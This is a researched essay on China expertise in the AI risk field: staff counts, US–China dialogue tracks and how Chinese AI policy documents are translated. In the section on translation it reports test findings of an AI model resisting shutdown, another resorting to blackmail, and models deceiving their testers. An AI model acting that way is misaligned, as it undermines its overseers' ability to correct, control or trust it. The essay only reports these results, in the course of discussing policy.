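# China Expertise and Contacts with Chinese Policymakers in the AI Risk Field

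## The claim that the AI risk field lacks China expertise

The AI risk field is a loose group of research institutes, policy groups and grant-makers whose stated aim is to reduce the risk of very large-scale harm from artificial intelligence. Their concerns include AI systems escaping human control, small groups using AI to make biological weapons, and a war between great powers in which AI plays a part. Most of these organizations are in the United States and Britain, and many have roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good.

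People in the AI risk field have said for years that it lacks China expertise. They mean that catastrophic-risk organizations employ too few people who can work from Chinese policy documents and have too few contacts among the officials and scientists who shape Chinese AI policy. They usually also assume that more such people and contacts would make a catastrophe less likely, which could be false even if the shortage is real.

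China matters to the AI risk field partly because it builds the technology. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a long-running US–China dialogue on AI, described the US and China as the countries leading the AI revolution. A safety practice that doesn't reach China does nothing about models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The Chinese state also regulates AI, and began doing so earlier than many Western readers assume. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a career review from 80,000 Hours, an advisory organization with its origins in effective altruism, notes that Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms. A Chinese governance framework from 2025 acknowledges loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons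 as serious threats.

China also matters for international agreements on AI safety. The career review treats safety from advanced AI as a global public good: everyone benefits when one country takes precautions, but only that country bears the burden, such as slower progress. Countries left to themselves will therefore take too few precautions, and an agreement that left out either of the two leading developers, China and the United States, would not fix that. China has at least been willing to sign general statements. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and China co-sponsored a US-led United Nations resolution on safe AI in 2024 (Siddiqui et al., 2025).

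Ignorance about any of this could do harm. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that after the launch of ChatGPT some influential people argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. Concordia has an interest in contradicting them, since much of its work assumes that they are wrong. But a Western official who believes them has no reason to seek an agreement, and if he doesn't know Chinese laws, standards and speeches, he is less able to check whether the argument is right.

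### Reading and reaching

The claim conflates two skills that require different people. The first is finding and understanding Chinese sources and judging how much weight they deserve. The second is being heard by people who shape policy in China.

Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, warn that machine translation cannot explain why an official Chinese text uses one term and avoids another, and that the Chinese government's own English versions sometimes differ from the Chinese in meaningful ways. Even with a correct translation, readers can disagree about a policy's purpose. One work on the list is a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that translates Chinese AI documents itself. The report implied that China wanted artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the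 full range of human abilities) in order to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals. Wagner and colleagues think the policies it quoted point to a more commercial aim, a larger market share for Chinese firms.

Reaching Chinese policymakers depends on standing, introductions and trust, and sometimes on nationality. In June 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then head of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, spoke at an AI congress in Tianjin whose hosts included China's Ministry of Science and Technology. People get such invitations because of their reputation, whether or not they can read the ministry's notices. Conversely, an analyst in London could read every Chinese draft standard on the day it appears and still be unknown in Beijing.

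A count of China-focused staff is therefore only a rough measure of the field's China expertise and contacts. These are people whose main work is Chinese AI, Chinese AI policy or contact with Chinese counterparts. They may have expertise, contacts or both, but an employee who works from translations and has no contacts has neither in full. Only some of them are Chinese-reading staff, who can use policy documents without a translator.

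The two capacities help each other. Someone who has read the drafts knows whom to approach and what that person has already said in public, and someone who talks with officials can learn which documents they take seriously. But funding one capacity does not automatically provide the other. Hiring more translators would not get anyone a meeting at a ministry, and a scientist with excellent friends in Beijing may still misjudge a regulation.

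### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

People who want to reach Chinese policymakers need a channel, meaning a repeatable way to exchange messages with them. Diplomats sort the talks that serve as channels into tracks, according to who takes part.

**Track I** means talks between governments. Chinese and American officials met to discuss AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a department of the Chinese Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), writes that the two governments held no further official talks on AI in the two years before their presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

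**Track 1.5** dialogues bring together officials and private experts. *Topics for track IIs*, from the US AI policy institute IAPS, describes them as unofficial talks that involve some government officials. On 25 August 2026, about 40 people met in Beijing for a dialogue held by the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists staff of Chinese government departments and American strategic and business figures as participants, and AI as one of several subjects, along with trade, healthcare and food security. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) is similar. Both outlets are Chinese state media, and both use the stock phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive", which reveals very little about what anyone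 said.

**Track II** dialogues involve only private experts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). As conveners, the two institutions invite the participants, set the agenda and enforce the rules. Edelman, who as a participant has a stake in how the format is judged, told Brookings that it lets people explore where policies might overlap while governments keep complete deniability. A drawback is that governments can also ignore the result.

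The word "private" could mislead here, because 80,000 Hours describes the members of the Tsinghua center as mostly retired government officials, and both Americans in the Brookings conversation have served in government. That experience is a good part of the appeal of Track II meetings, since it makes them a more promising channel to governments.

### From the 2018 guide to the current career review

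The best-known early statement of the claim is *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018). Benjamin Todd is a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. Brian Tse later founded Concordia AI, which works to fill the gap they described. This is no reason to disbelieve him, since people who see a gap often try to fill it. 80,000 Hours has since revised and retitled the guide, so some of the current text may have been written after 2018.

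The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* reports that many key organizations in effective altruism wanted to understand China better, but struggled to find people who combined a deep knowledge of the movement with knowledge of China, or people with connections to relevant Chinese experts. The guide cites no survey of employers for either shortage. It does cite 2013 figures for American universities, where about 61,000 students were learning Chinese and about 198,000 were learning French, but these describe the general supply of language students and don't show how many applicants an AI risk institute could find.

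As a rough guess, the guide proposed a small group of at least ten people with three or more years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. Four would work on AI and the rest on biological risks, foreign relations and other problems. The guide estimated that thirty or more people would have to seriously try this path to get ten.

The guide also argued against spreading effective altruism to a broad public in China, because enthusiasm without knowledge could leave a bad first impression that would be hard to undo, and because the Chinese state is wary of groups that try to bring about change from below. Early translations had gone badly. One candidate phrase for "existential risk" (生存危机) differs by a single character from the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil* (生化危机). The guide favored building a few strong connections with Chinese experts, and it named knowledge, rather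 than money, as the main bottleneck.

The 2018 guide reported no known Chinese organization working explicitly on long-term AI safety. The career review, which 80,000 Hours has kept up to date into 2026, lists laboratories at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Peking University that publish such work, along with several governance institutes. The review still claims that China expertise is scarce, with a guess dated 2021 that fewer than 100 people worldwide work full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI.

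That guess covers only people who work on coordination. It does not estimate how many of them read Chinese, and it excludes people who read Chinese AI policy full-time for other purposes. It therefore does not show that the field cannot read Chinese documents.

The recommendation has also become more guarded. 80,000 Hours labels the older guide "Recommended" and the career review "Sometimes recommended", and describes the investigation behind the review as shallow. It expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because success requires being in the right place, judging well, and working on a coordination problem that is solvable but would not have been solved anyway. It warns that clumsy efforts could do harm, but still recommends the path to people who suit it because their impact could, in rare cases, be very large.

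### The opposite view

The opposite view is that China expertise is plentiful outside the field, and that catastrophic-risk organizations need only use it. This view seems to have no founding text comparable to the 2018 guide. The evidence for it comes largely from people who are worried about a shortage. The reading list by Wagner and colleagues has well over a hundred items, many from institutions that would exist without any concern about rogue AI, such as the Carnegie Endowment, Brookings, RAND, and the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. The career review says that the West has a lot of interest in China affairs. A risk organization that wants to know what a new Chinese regulation means can read what experts at these institutions publish, or call one of them.

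The 2018 guide responds that outside experts are hard to use, because organizations find it difficult to apply assessments from someone who knows China well but cannot "speak the language of effective altruism". This is partly right, since a specialist in Chinese trade policy may have no view on which AI risks matter most. But it also means that the shortage is partly due to the job description. Deep knowledge of China and deep involvement in effective altruism are both uncommon, so an employer who insists on both in one person will always find few candidates. The field could also learn to use advice from experts who do not already talk like its members.

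Another reply is that there are few China experts outside the field either. Schneider and Prasad (2022), in *War between the US and China*, estimate that only about 700 people in the United States research China for a living outside the government. Elsewhere in the essay they give the number as 600, and they warn that their estimates could be off by a factor of two. They find perhaps five people working on semiconductor policy. By comparison, they note, the Federal Reserve alone employs over 400 economists with doctorates. Jordan Schneider is well placed to know, since he runs ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China, but he also has a stake in the conclusion, since the essay asks philanthropists to fund work like his.

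A total of 700 is small for informing all of American policy towards the world's second-largest economy, but it is far more than the ten specialists the 2018 guide wanted. The field would have met that target if it could draw on one in seventy of them. The total doesn't show how many of the 700 know anything about AI.

A longtime CIA analyst of China raised another objection in comments that Schneider posted under the essay. The analyst thought that better public analysis of China would be good and very cheap, but that lack of understanding was not a major contributor to the risk of war or to the most important parts of US policy. Material factors, ideology and the self-interest of organizations mattered more, in the analyst's view. If the analyst is right, settling the two camps' dispute over numbers would reveal little about how to reduce the danger.

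The opposite view is much stronger for written material about China than for contacts with Chinese policymakers. Once a translation is public, a risk institute can use it whether or not the translator shares its worries. Contacts are harder to share. A trade scholar who has known a Chinese vice-minister for twenty years will probably use that relationship to discuss trade, and may be unwilling to risk it by raising a stranger's concern about runaway AI. So the field could have plenty to read and still have hardly anyone who can pass a message to Chinese policymakers.

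Which side has the better of the argument turns on questions of fact and judgement, best taken in this order:

1. How many people in the field work on China, and what do they do?
2. How does a Chinese policy document reach a Western reader, and what gets lost on the way?
3. How do Western analysts gain first-hand experience of China, and why have fewer done so since 2020?
4. Where does China make its AI policy, and at which points can a foreigner reach the people who make it?
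5. What do Concordia AI and the other organizations that link the two sides actually do?
6. How do conveners run unofficial dialogues on AI, and what comes out of them?
7. What legal, political and security risks do the people who do this work take on, or create for others?
8. When Chinese AI has surprised the West, did the West lack information or fail to use it?
9. Is language the scarcer resource, or access and trust?
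10. What would one more channel to Chinese policymakers add to those that already exist?

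## How many people in the field work on China

The only published estimate seems to be 80,000 Hours' guess of fewer than 100 people. 80,000 Hours reached it by guessing that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance (research and policy work on how societies should manage AI), and that fewer than 10% of them were actively trying to improve China–Western coordination. That makes 100 an upper limit, but two sentences later 80,000 Hours treats it as the estimate and writes of "only around 100 people".

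The evidence for the 10% is in a footnote. In October 2021, 80,000 Hours counted the staff, affiliates and research fellows of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research institute with American and British arms, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose board includes people from Microsoft, Apple and the American Civil Liberties Union. Three of the 60 people worked on China-related topics. That is 5%, which would mean about 50 people worldwide, half the upper limit.

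Three out of sixty is weak evidence. The 60 were not a random sample of the field, since 80,000 Hours chose the two organizations for their prominence, and the Partnership on AI has a much broader mission than preventing catastrophes. Even a random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%, or 10 to 140 people in a field of 1,000. "China-related topics" is also broader than "coordination". An analyst who studies Chinese chipmaking to help the US stay ahead works on a China-related topic, but few people would call that coordination.

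The figure is also about five years old. The career review has been updated to cover a Chinese visa for foreign scientists that began in October 2025, but its head-count is still a guess from 2021, and readers who miss the date will mistake it for a current estimate.

### Redoing the sum

The field has grown since 2021. A 2025 tally of AI safety organizations, based mostly on their websites, included about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research (two half-time workers make one full-time equivalent). It also included 489 in policy, governance and advocacy, spread across 45 organizations. If 5% to 10% of this second group worked on China, that would be about 24 to 49 people.

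Both results are lower than the old ones, but they don't show that people left, because the 2025 tally covers organizations concerned with AI safety, whereas 80,000 Hours guessed at the size of AI governance as a whole, including people who work on privacy or bias. The tallies are also rough. In the discussion of one from 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a participant found 21 fellows at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge but settled on a conservative estimate of 5, because many of them worked at other organizations. The 2025 tally counted 25 people at the same center, and a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

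The 5% needs checking too, and three organizations publish lists of their people that allow a rough check. GovAI's *Team* page had 60 staff and 26 affiliates in late 2026. None of the staff had China in their job title, but one affiliate was Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had 38 staff on its *Our people* page in July 2026. They included a Korea representative, a Middle East advisor and leads for Britain, Europe and the United Nations, but nobody with China in their title. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, listed 61 people in April 2026, most of them affiliates. Seven of the 61 appear to make up its China group.

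The three lists have 185 entries, but seven people appear on two of them, which leaves 178 people. Eight of the 178, or 4.5%, work mainly on China. That is very close to the 2021 figure of 5%, but the match is partly luck, because the result depends largely on which organizations are counted. Oxford has seven people who work mainly on China out of 61, or 11%, while GovAI and the Future of Life Institute together have one out of 124.

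### Counting people one by one

A better method is to look for the people themselves, which requires deciding whom to count. Reasonable choices include staff who focus on China, staff who read Chinese, and people who deal regularly with Chinese counterparts.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has three research areas, and US–China competition is one of two topics in the third. Its China specialists include Karson Elmgren, who focuses on China according to his profile at the Institute for Security and Technology, and Clarissa Koh, who works on international AI governance and the AI landscape in China, according to IAPS. A third specialist, Oliver Guest, was on the IAPS international governance and China team in 2025.

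The second is the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Fynn Heide directs the forum. Saad Siddiqui, who also appears on the Oxford list, supports the dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Emmie Hine studies Chinese AI governance and, according to ChinaFile, writes the forum's fortnightly newsletter, the *China AI Bulletin*.

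| Organization and date | People considered | Main work is China | Chinese skill or degree stated | Regular Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, late 2026 | 60 staff | 0 by job title | Not stated | Not stated |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 38 staff | 0 by job title | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026 | 61, mostly affiliates | 7 | 2 | 2 |
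| IAPS, 2025 or undated | 3 biographies | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe AI Forum, 2025–2026 | 3 biographies | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total, each person once | | 12 | 3 | 3 |

Twelve people, then, work mainly on China. Including Yawen Duan and Isabella Duan, two more researchers at the Safe AI Forum, would bring the count to fourteen. MATS, a research training program, describes Yawen Duan's work at the forum as international coordination and technical governance, and Isabella Duan is a senior policy researcher. Much of their work probably involves China, but their biographies don't describe it as their main subject.

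Heide, Siddiqui and Kwan Yee Ng are the three with regular counterparts. According to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Ng leads projects on international cooperation at Concordia AI. Since Concordia is in Beijing, a count limited to organizations outside China would exclude her, even though she is on the Oxford list.

The language column is the least reliable. The Oxford Internet Institute describes Kayla Blomquist as professionally fluent in Mandarin, and Just Security says the same of Scott Singer. Hine's degree in computer science and Chinese is strong evidence that she can read Chinese, but it doesn't show how well she reads it today. There is no statement about the other nine people's Chinese, though in several cases the omission seems accidental. Heide used to research Chinese data and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS)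 in Berlin and at two consultancies, Sinolytics and Trivium China. It would be odd to do that for years without reading Chinese. Ng has a master's degree from Peking University. Guest studied modern languages at Cambridge, but his biography doesn't say which ones.

So three is a minimum, and the real number could be most of the twelve. A person's surname doesn't show whether they can read a Chinese regulation, and even an explicit statement about their background can leave this unclear. In 2025 IAPS noted that one of its managers, Shaun Ee, spoke Mandarin and had a master's degree from Peking University, but neither fact quite establishes that he could work from a draft standard without a translator. An employer could settle the matter by asking its staff and publishing the total without naming anyone.

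### What staff pages miss

**Job titles don't show what people know about China.** Heide studied Chinese AI policy at GovAI as a research scholar. GovAI had sixteen research scholars in late 2026, and the title doesn't show which of them, if any, are doing the same. Nicole Wong helps run GovAI's fellowships but, according to her GovAI profile, previously researched Chinese AI governance and catastrophic risk. Nikki Sun manages research and programs at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and earlier studied the effect of AI on jobs in China for Chatham House, a London think tank. Wong and Sun could probably answer a colleague's question about China, but they are not currently China-focused staff and are not among the twelve.

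Websites can also be out of date when people change jobs. By June 2026 Ee had left IAPS and was working as a consultant, according to Lawfare. Yawen Duan's MATS profile lists his former employer, Concordia AI, at the top and his current one in the text below. Sometimes a whole team moves at once. The Safe AI Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and became independent in May 2025, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). A count of FAR.AI's China-focused staff would drop sharply after that month, even though nobody lost a job.

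It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and count the same person twice. Blomquist is a doctoral student at Oxford, an affiliate of the Oxford initiative and one of three people on the Future of Life Institute's *US-China AI Governance Fellows* page. Hine is a researcher at the Safe AI Forum and an affiliate of Concordia. Singer co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, another research group, and would be counted again there.

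Publications can also make the field look larger than it is, because some are by people already counted. The Carnegie Endowment in Washington published *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), about CnAISDA, which China's leading AI institutions set up as their counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. All three writers are already among the twelve, so the paper is not evidence of further China expertise at Carnegie. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries. Of its eight authors, Siddiqui is on the Oxford list, and two others are on GovAI's page, one as an affiliate and one as a board member.

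The count leaves out contractors and people on short fellowships, though some of them are clearly part of the field's China expertise. Julia Chen, an independent researcher with advanced Mandarin, spent six years in Beijing at ByteDance, Amazon Web Services and Concordia AI, and has consulted for at least two AI governance organizations. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI innovation and governance, was a fellow or affiliate at GovAI, The Future Society and Concordia AI before becoming a research fellow at MATS.

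The count should also include people at several institutions. CSET must employ or hire some who would qualify, given its translation work, and RAND and Carnegie have some too. AI companies may have fewer. 80,000 Hours suspects that leading American and British AI companies rarely advertise governance jobs focused on China, and suggests that people with the right background might create such a role for themselves. It is also unsure how much room GovAI and similar research groups have for full-time China specialists.

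With these additions, a few dozen people outside China seems a fair guess, and the revised sum gives about the same number. This agreement is only mild support, because the two methods share some of their data. But the true number could be several hundred only if both methods missed a great many specialists.

### Whether the gap is large

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *China AI Governance* page says there is little research into China's AI industry and governance, and even less that turns such knowledge into practical proposals. The initiative gives no figures, and it has a reason to think more is needed because one of its own groups does this research. People who think the gap is small can point to the hundreds of China specialists at general think tanks, or to the Chinese researchers who work on AI governance in China. Much of the disagreement is about whom to count, which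 changes the total enormously.

| Who is included | Running total |
|---|---|
| People whose main work is China at the five organizations | 12 |
| The two further researchers at the Safe AI Forum | 14 |
| Chen, Loke and two more Future of Life Institute fellows | 18 |
| Three organizations in China: Concordia AI, CnAISDA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | about 40 |
| General China researchers in the United States, outside government | about 740 |
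| Chinese think tanks and university departments that work on AI | thousands |

The fourth row uses the 2025 tally, which lists 8 full-time equivalents at Concordia, 10 at CnAISDA and 5 at the Beijing Institute. The three add 22 rather than 23, because Ng is already counted in the first row. The CnAISDA figure is especially doubtful, because CnAISDA is a network whose members have their own employers.

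The fifth row relies on Schneider and Prasad's estimate of 700, which they say could be off by a factor of two, so the running total could be anywhere from about 390 to 1,440. The uncertainty in this one estimate is many times larger than the whole specialist count. The estimate also excludes Europe, and therefore MERICS.

Most of the 700, who include analysts at places like Brookings, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security, work on trade, Taiwan, the Chinese military or party politics. How many of them belong in the count depends on how many follow AI closely, and no one seems to have published that proportion. If it were one in twenty, they would add 35 people and nearly double the fourth row, but if it were one in a hundred, they would add only seven.

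Institutions' own lists of experts are too broad to show how many people work mainly on China. The experts on the Brookings Global China project include Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China center, but also a visiting fellow in international diplomacy and another at its center for technology innovation. Being listed shows that someone has contributed to a project about China, but not that China is their main work.

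The case for including general analysts is that people move between general China analysis and the field, as Heide did. Some general institutions also have contacts that would be useful to the risk organizations. Jing Qian, who manages the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, coordinates a series of Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues, according to ChinaFile. He would count under the third definition, which is having regular Chinese counterparts. It makes little sense to leave such people out of a list of those who could explain a Chinese regulation or make an introduction in Beijing, but even less to include all 700 in a count of people who spend the working week on catastrophic risk from Chinese AI.

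Including everyone in China has a similar problem on a larger scale. 80,000 Hours lists eight Chinese think tanks and university institutes that do AI-related work, including CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and says together they have thousands of members. Most of these people presumably work on telecoms, industrial policy or diplomacy. The staff of smaller centers can also be hard to count. *Team*, the staff page of an AI ethics and governance center directed by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, includes collaborating fellows in Munich, Cambridge, Eindhoven and Pretoria, and its research fellows have posts at the academy's Institute of Automation. It is hard to say how many of them the center employs.

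Still, the count should include at least some people in China, because coordination requires people on both sides. Leaving them all out would also exclude Concordia, which Western organizations rely on for much of their contact with Chinese researchers. The fourth row, about 40 people, is therefore the most useful single figure for identifiable specialists, though it should be somewhat higher to allow for CSET, RAND and the others.

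Whether 40 is too few depends on how many the field needs, and there is almost no evidence on that. The 2018 guide set a target of four AI specialists, and the field has passed it even on a strict count. Counting only people whose main job is at a catastrophic-risk organization outside China, and excluding the Oxford affiliates and doctoral students, the field has six: three at IAPS and three at the Safe AI Forum. But the target predates ChatGPT, DeepSeek's models and most of China's AI regulations. Nobody seems to have published a newer one, so people who call the present number too small are relying on their own judgment of how much work there is to do.

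## How a Chinese policy document reaches a Western reader

A large part of that work is getting documents from Chinese websites to people who can use them. After a Chinese body issues a text, someone has to notice it, judge how much authority it has, translate it, interpret it and pass the result to a decision-maker. One analyst may do all of this in an afternoon. Early mistakes tend to survive because the decision-maker may see only a few lines of English and have no easy way to check them.

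Even specialists miss things. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, follows Chinese AI closely for his translation newsletter, ChinAI. In 2024 CAICT launched a set of safety tests for AI models, covering topics that included power-seeking and hostility to humanity. When Ding checked on the tests in 2025, the latest update covered only hallucination (models stating falsehoods), and he concluded that CAICT had narrowed its scope. He later acknowledged in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Until then, anyone relying on him had reason to think that CAICT was losing interest in dangerous capabilities.

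Judging authority takes knowledge that the text may not supply. Concordia AI's newsletter covered four very different kinds of text in a single issue from spring 2026, AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*:

- The CAC and four other agencies had issued a final regulation on AI companions, which would bind companies from 15 July.
- TC260 had published a 90-page research report on AI agents, which proposed eight standards that did not yet exist.
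- Law scholars at Nanjing University had released an "AI Basic Law 1.0", a 13-page proposal with no legal force.
- Two articles in state media had argued against passing a comprehensive AI law at all.

The full title of the Nanjing text includes the words "Expert Recommendation Draft". A reader who saw only the first half could easily conclude that China was about to legislate.

Drafts cause a related problem, because an analyst who translates a draft but doesn't check the final version may describe a requirement that was dropped. The December 2025 draft of the regulation on AI companions required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The final version asks only for necessary intervention, such as offering help and contacting a guardian or emergency contact.

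### The translators

English-speaking readers depend on a few outlets. CSET translates whole documents, while DigiChina combines translations with commentary. The newsletter Geopolitechs explains developments in Chinese technology policy. ChinAI and Concordia's *AI Safety in China* are particularly useful for learning how documents are selected and interpreted, because both include the reasons for choosing a document along with an analysis of it.

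Ding describes his translations as "(sometimes) weekly". They are free to read, and voluntary subscriptions help pay contributors. Readers vote on what he covers next. Early in 2026 they chose a CAICT report on AI safety governance, although Ding had hoped for an article about people who resist AI. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, he translated the first half of a slide version, promised notes on the second half for the following week, and asked for help translating the full report. ChinAI, which many specialists read, is thus largely one professor's project, and its coverage depends partly on his free time and his readers' interests.

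Concordia mostly summarizes documents, typically giving the background, then the content, then what it thinks follows. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, is especially good at judging how much authority a document has. Issue 24, from December 2025, covered a report that warned of AI risks to human survival. The report came from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. Concordia thought the report could influence the CAC, but pointed out that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts, rather than political leaders, were driving the discussion.

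Concordia also takes part in what it covers. By spring 2026 it had joined TC260's working group on AI safety, so it can see standards being made, but it also has relationships to protect. Its newsletter still prints findings that don't suit Concordia's case that China cares about AI risk, as in its account of CAICT's November report.

### Does translation run one way?

Ding has long argued that translation runs mostly one way, with people in China following English-language work on AI closely while Westerners read little of what the Chinese write. The full version of the report his readers chose, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety/security governance"), is good evidence for the Chinese half of this claim. It cites an experiment by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. It also describes Anthropic's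 finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of one test scenario, and the capability thresholds that METR, an American evaluation organization, uses to judge when models could cause severe harm. Ding took the slide version as a sign that Chinese scholars and policymakers are very well informed about AI governance abroad.

Western institutions sometimes translate documents themselves. The British government published a Chinese-language summary of the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the risks of advanced AI and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

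One Chinese report is not enough to establish the other half of the claim. Many of the CAICT report's footnotes lead directly to English papers and company documents, which suggests that CAICT's researchers read them in the original, so "translation" is not quite the right word. The asymmetry may be mostly in language skills. If so, Western organizations could reduce it by translating more, but they would still depend on what the translators chose.

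Chinese institutions also publish in English. The State Council released its November 2025 white paper on arms control in both languages, as did the World Internet Conference committee with its report. But official English is a poor substitute for the original. *Lost in translation*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a study by Sabine Mokry that compared the Chinese and English versions of 91 foreign policy statements. In 70% of the substantive differences between versions, the Chinese one signalled "more illegitimate ambitions". The study was about foreign policy in general, but a reader who uses only the English versions will tend to see the milder one.

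### One report and two summaries

CAICT released a long report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, and both newsletters almost certainly describe this same document. Both refer to a CAICT safety report from that month that tested 15 coding models, and they give the same ratings: one model with controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. The only discrepancy is the length, which Concordia gives as 58 pages and Ding as 40. The January 2026 report is a different document, although it has 2025 on its cover and its title, in Ding's English, differs from the November one only by the word "Governance".

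| | AI Safety in China | ChinAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2025 | 2026, before June |
| Loss of control | Very severe but unlikely soon; "medium-low priority" | Not in the summary |
| Coding models | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts | Most results don't identify the model |
| Other points | No discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks | 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories |

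Concordia explains that CAICT prioritizes risks for governance by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe, likely harms that already occur in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less serious. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence ranks below them because CAICT thinks it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

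Ding's summary doesn't mention any of this. He wrote that he had read only half of the report, and he linked to a full translation. He was interested that CAICT had found serious weaknesses in Chinese models but mostly withheld the models' names. He also reported that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly, an odd flaw discovered at Peking University.

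Both summaries are correct, but they would leave a busy official with different impressions. An official who read only Ding would learn that CAICT tests models for misuse in cyberattacks, but nothing about its view of loss of control. Concordia's summary includes the ranking, which is easy to distort when repeated. It is fair to say that a Chinese government think tank accepts that AI could escape human control, with very severe results, and also that it gives this risk a medium-low priority. An advocate of cooperation will be tempted to repeat only the first point, and a skeptic only the second. Both should add that a think tank's ranking is not the policy of the ministry above it.

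Besides the November ranking, CAICT addressed the subject in its January report, which named failures of value alignment, and even loss of control (技术失控), among the systemic problems that make it necessary to prepare for unknown risks. The report also described global attention as moving from broad, large-scale risks to concrete ones that hold back industry, and its practical advice is mainly about these. CAICT seems to take loss of control seriously as a possibility while spending most of its effort on other problems. Selective quotation could therefore make CAICT look either alarmed or complacent.

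In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) found no established definition of *shikong* (失控, "loss of control") for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, the term can mean that a machine no longer works according to its rules, or that people can no longer steer it. A factory robot with a broken sensor would fit the first meaning. Western readers who see "loss of control" in a translation are likely to think of an AI system that resists its operators, but the Chinese writer may have meant something much more ordinary.

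### What *anquan* covers

The most common word in these documents, *anquan* (安全), is also the hardest to translate. It covers both "safety", which in English suggests protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which suggests protection from enemies. A translator who picks either English word loses part of the meaning.

A reader who sees only "safety" will probably think of the concerns of Western AI safety researchers and miss the politics. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued this in 2025, in reply to Western writers who saw Chinese and international views of AI safety converging. They included Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Singer's evidence included a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of them had also contributed to a national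 standard that lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programs and answered with set statements about the government's support for ethnic cultures. The test was small, but it suggests that political controls affect what users see, even in English.

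Readers who translate *anquan* only as "security" make the opposite mistake, because Chinese AI *anquan* then sounds like just censorship and cyber defence. In the January report, CAICT uses the word for poisoned training data, hallucination, emotional dependence on chatbots, and models that deceive their testers. CAICT also led a new version of the companies' pledge in July 2025, which added the prevention of risks from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

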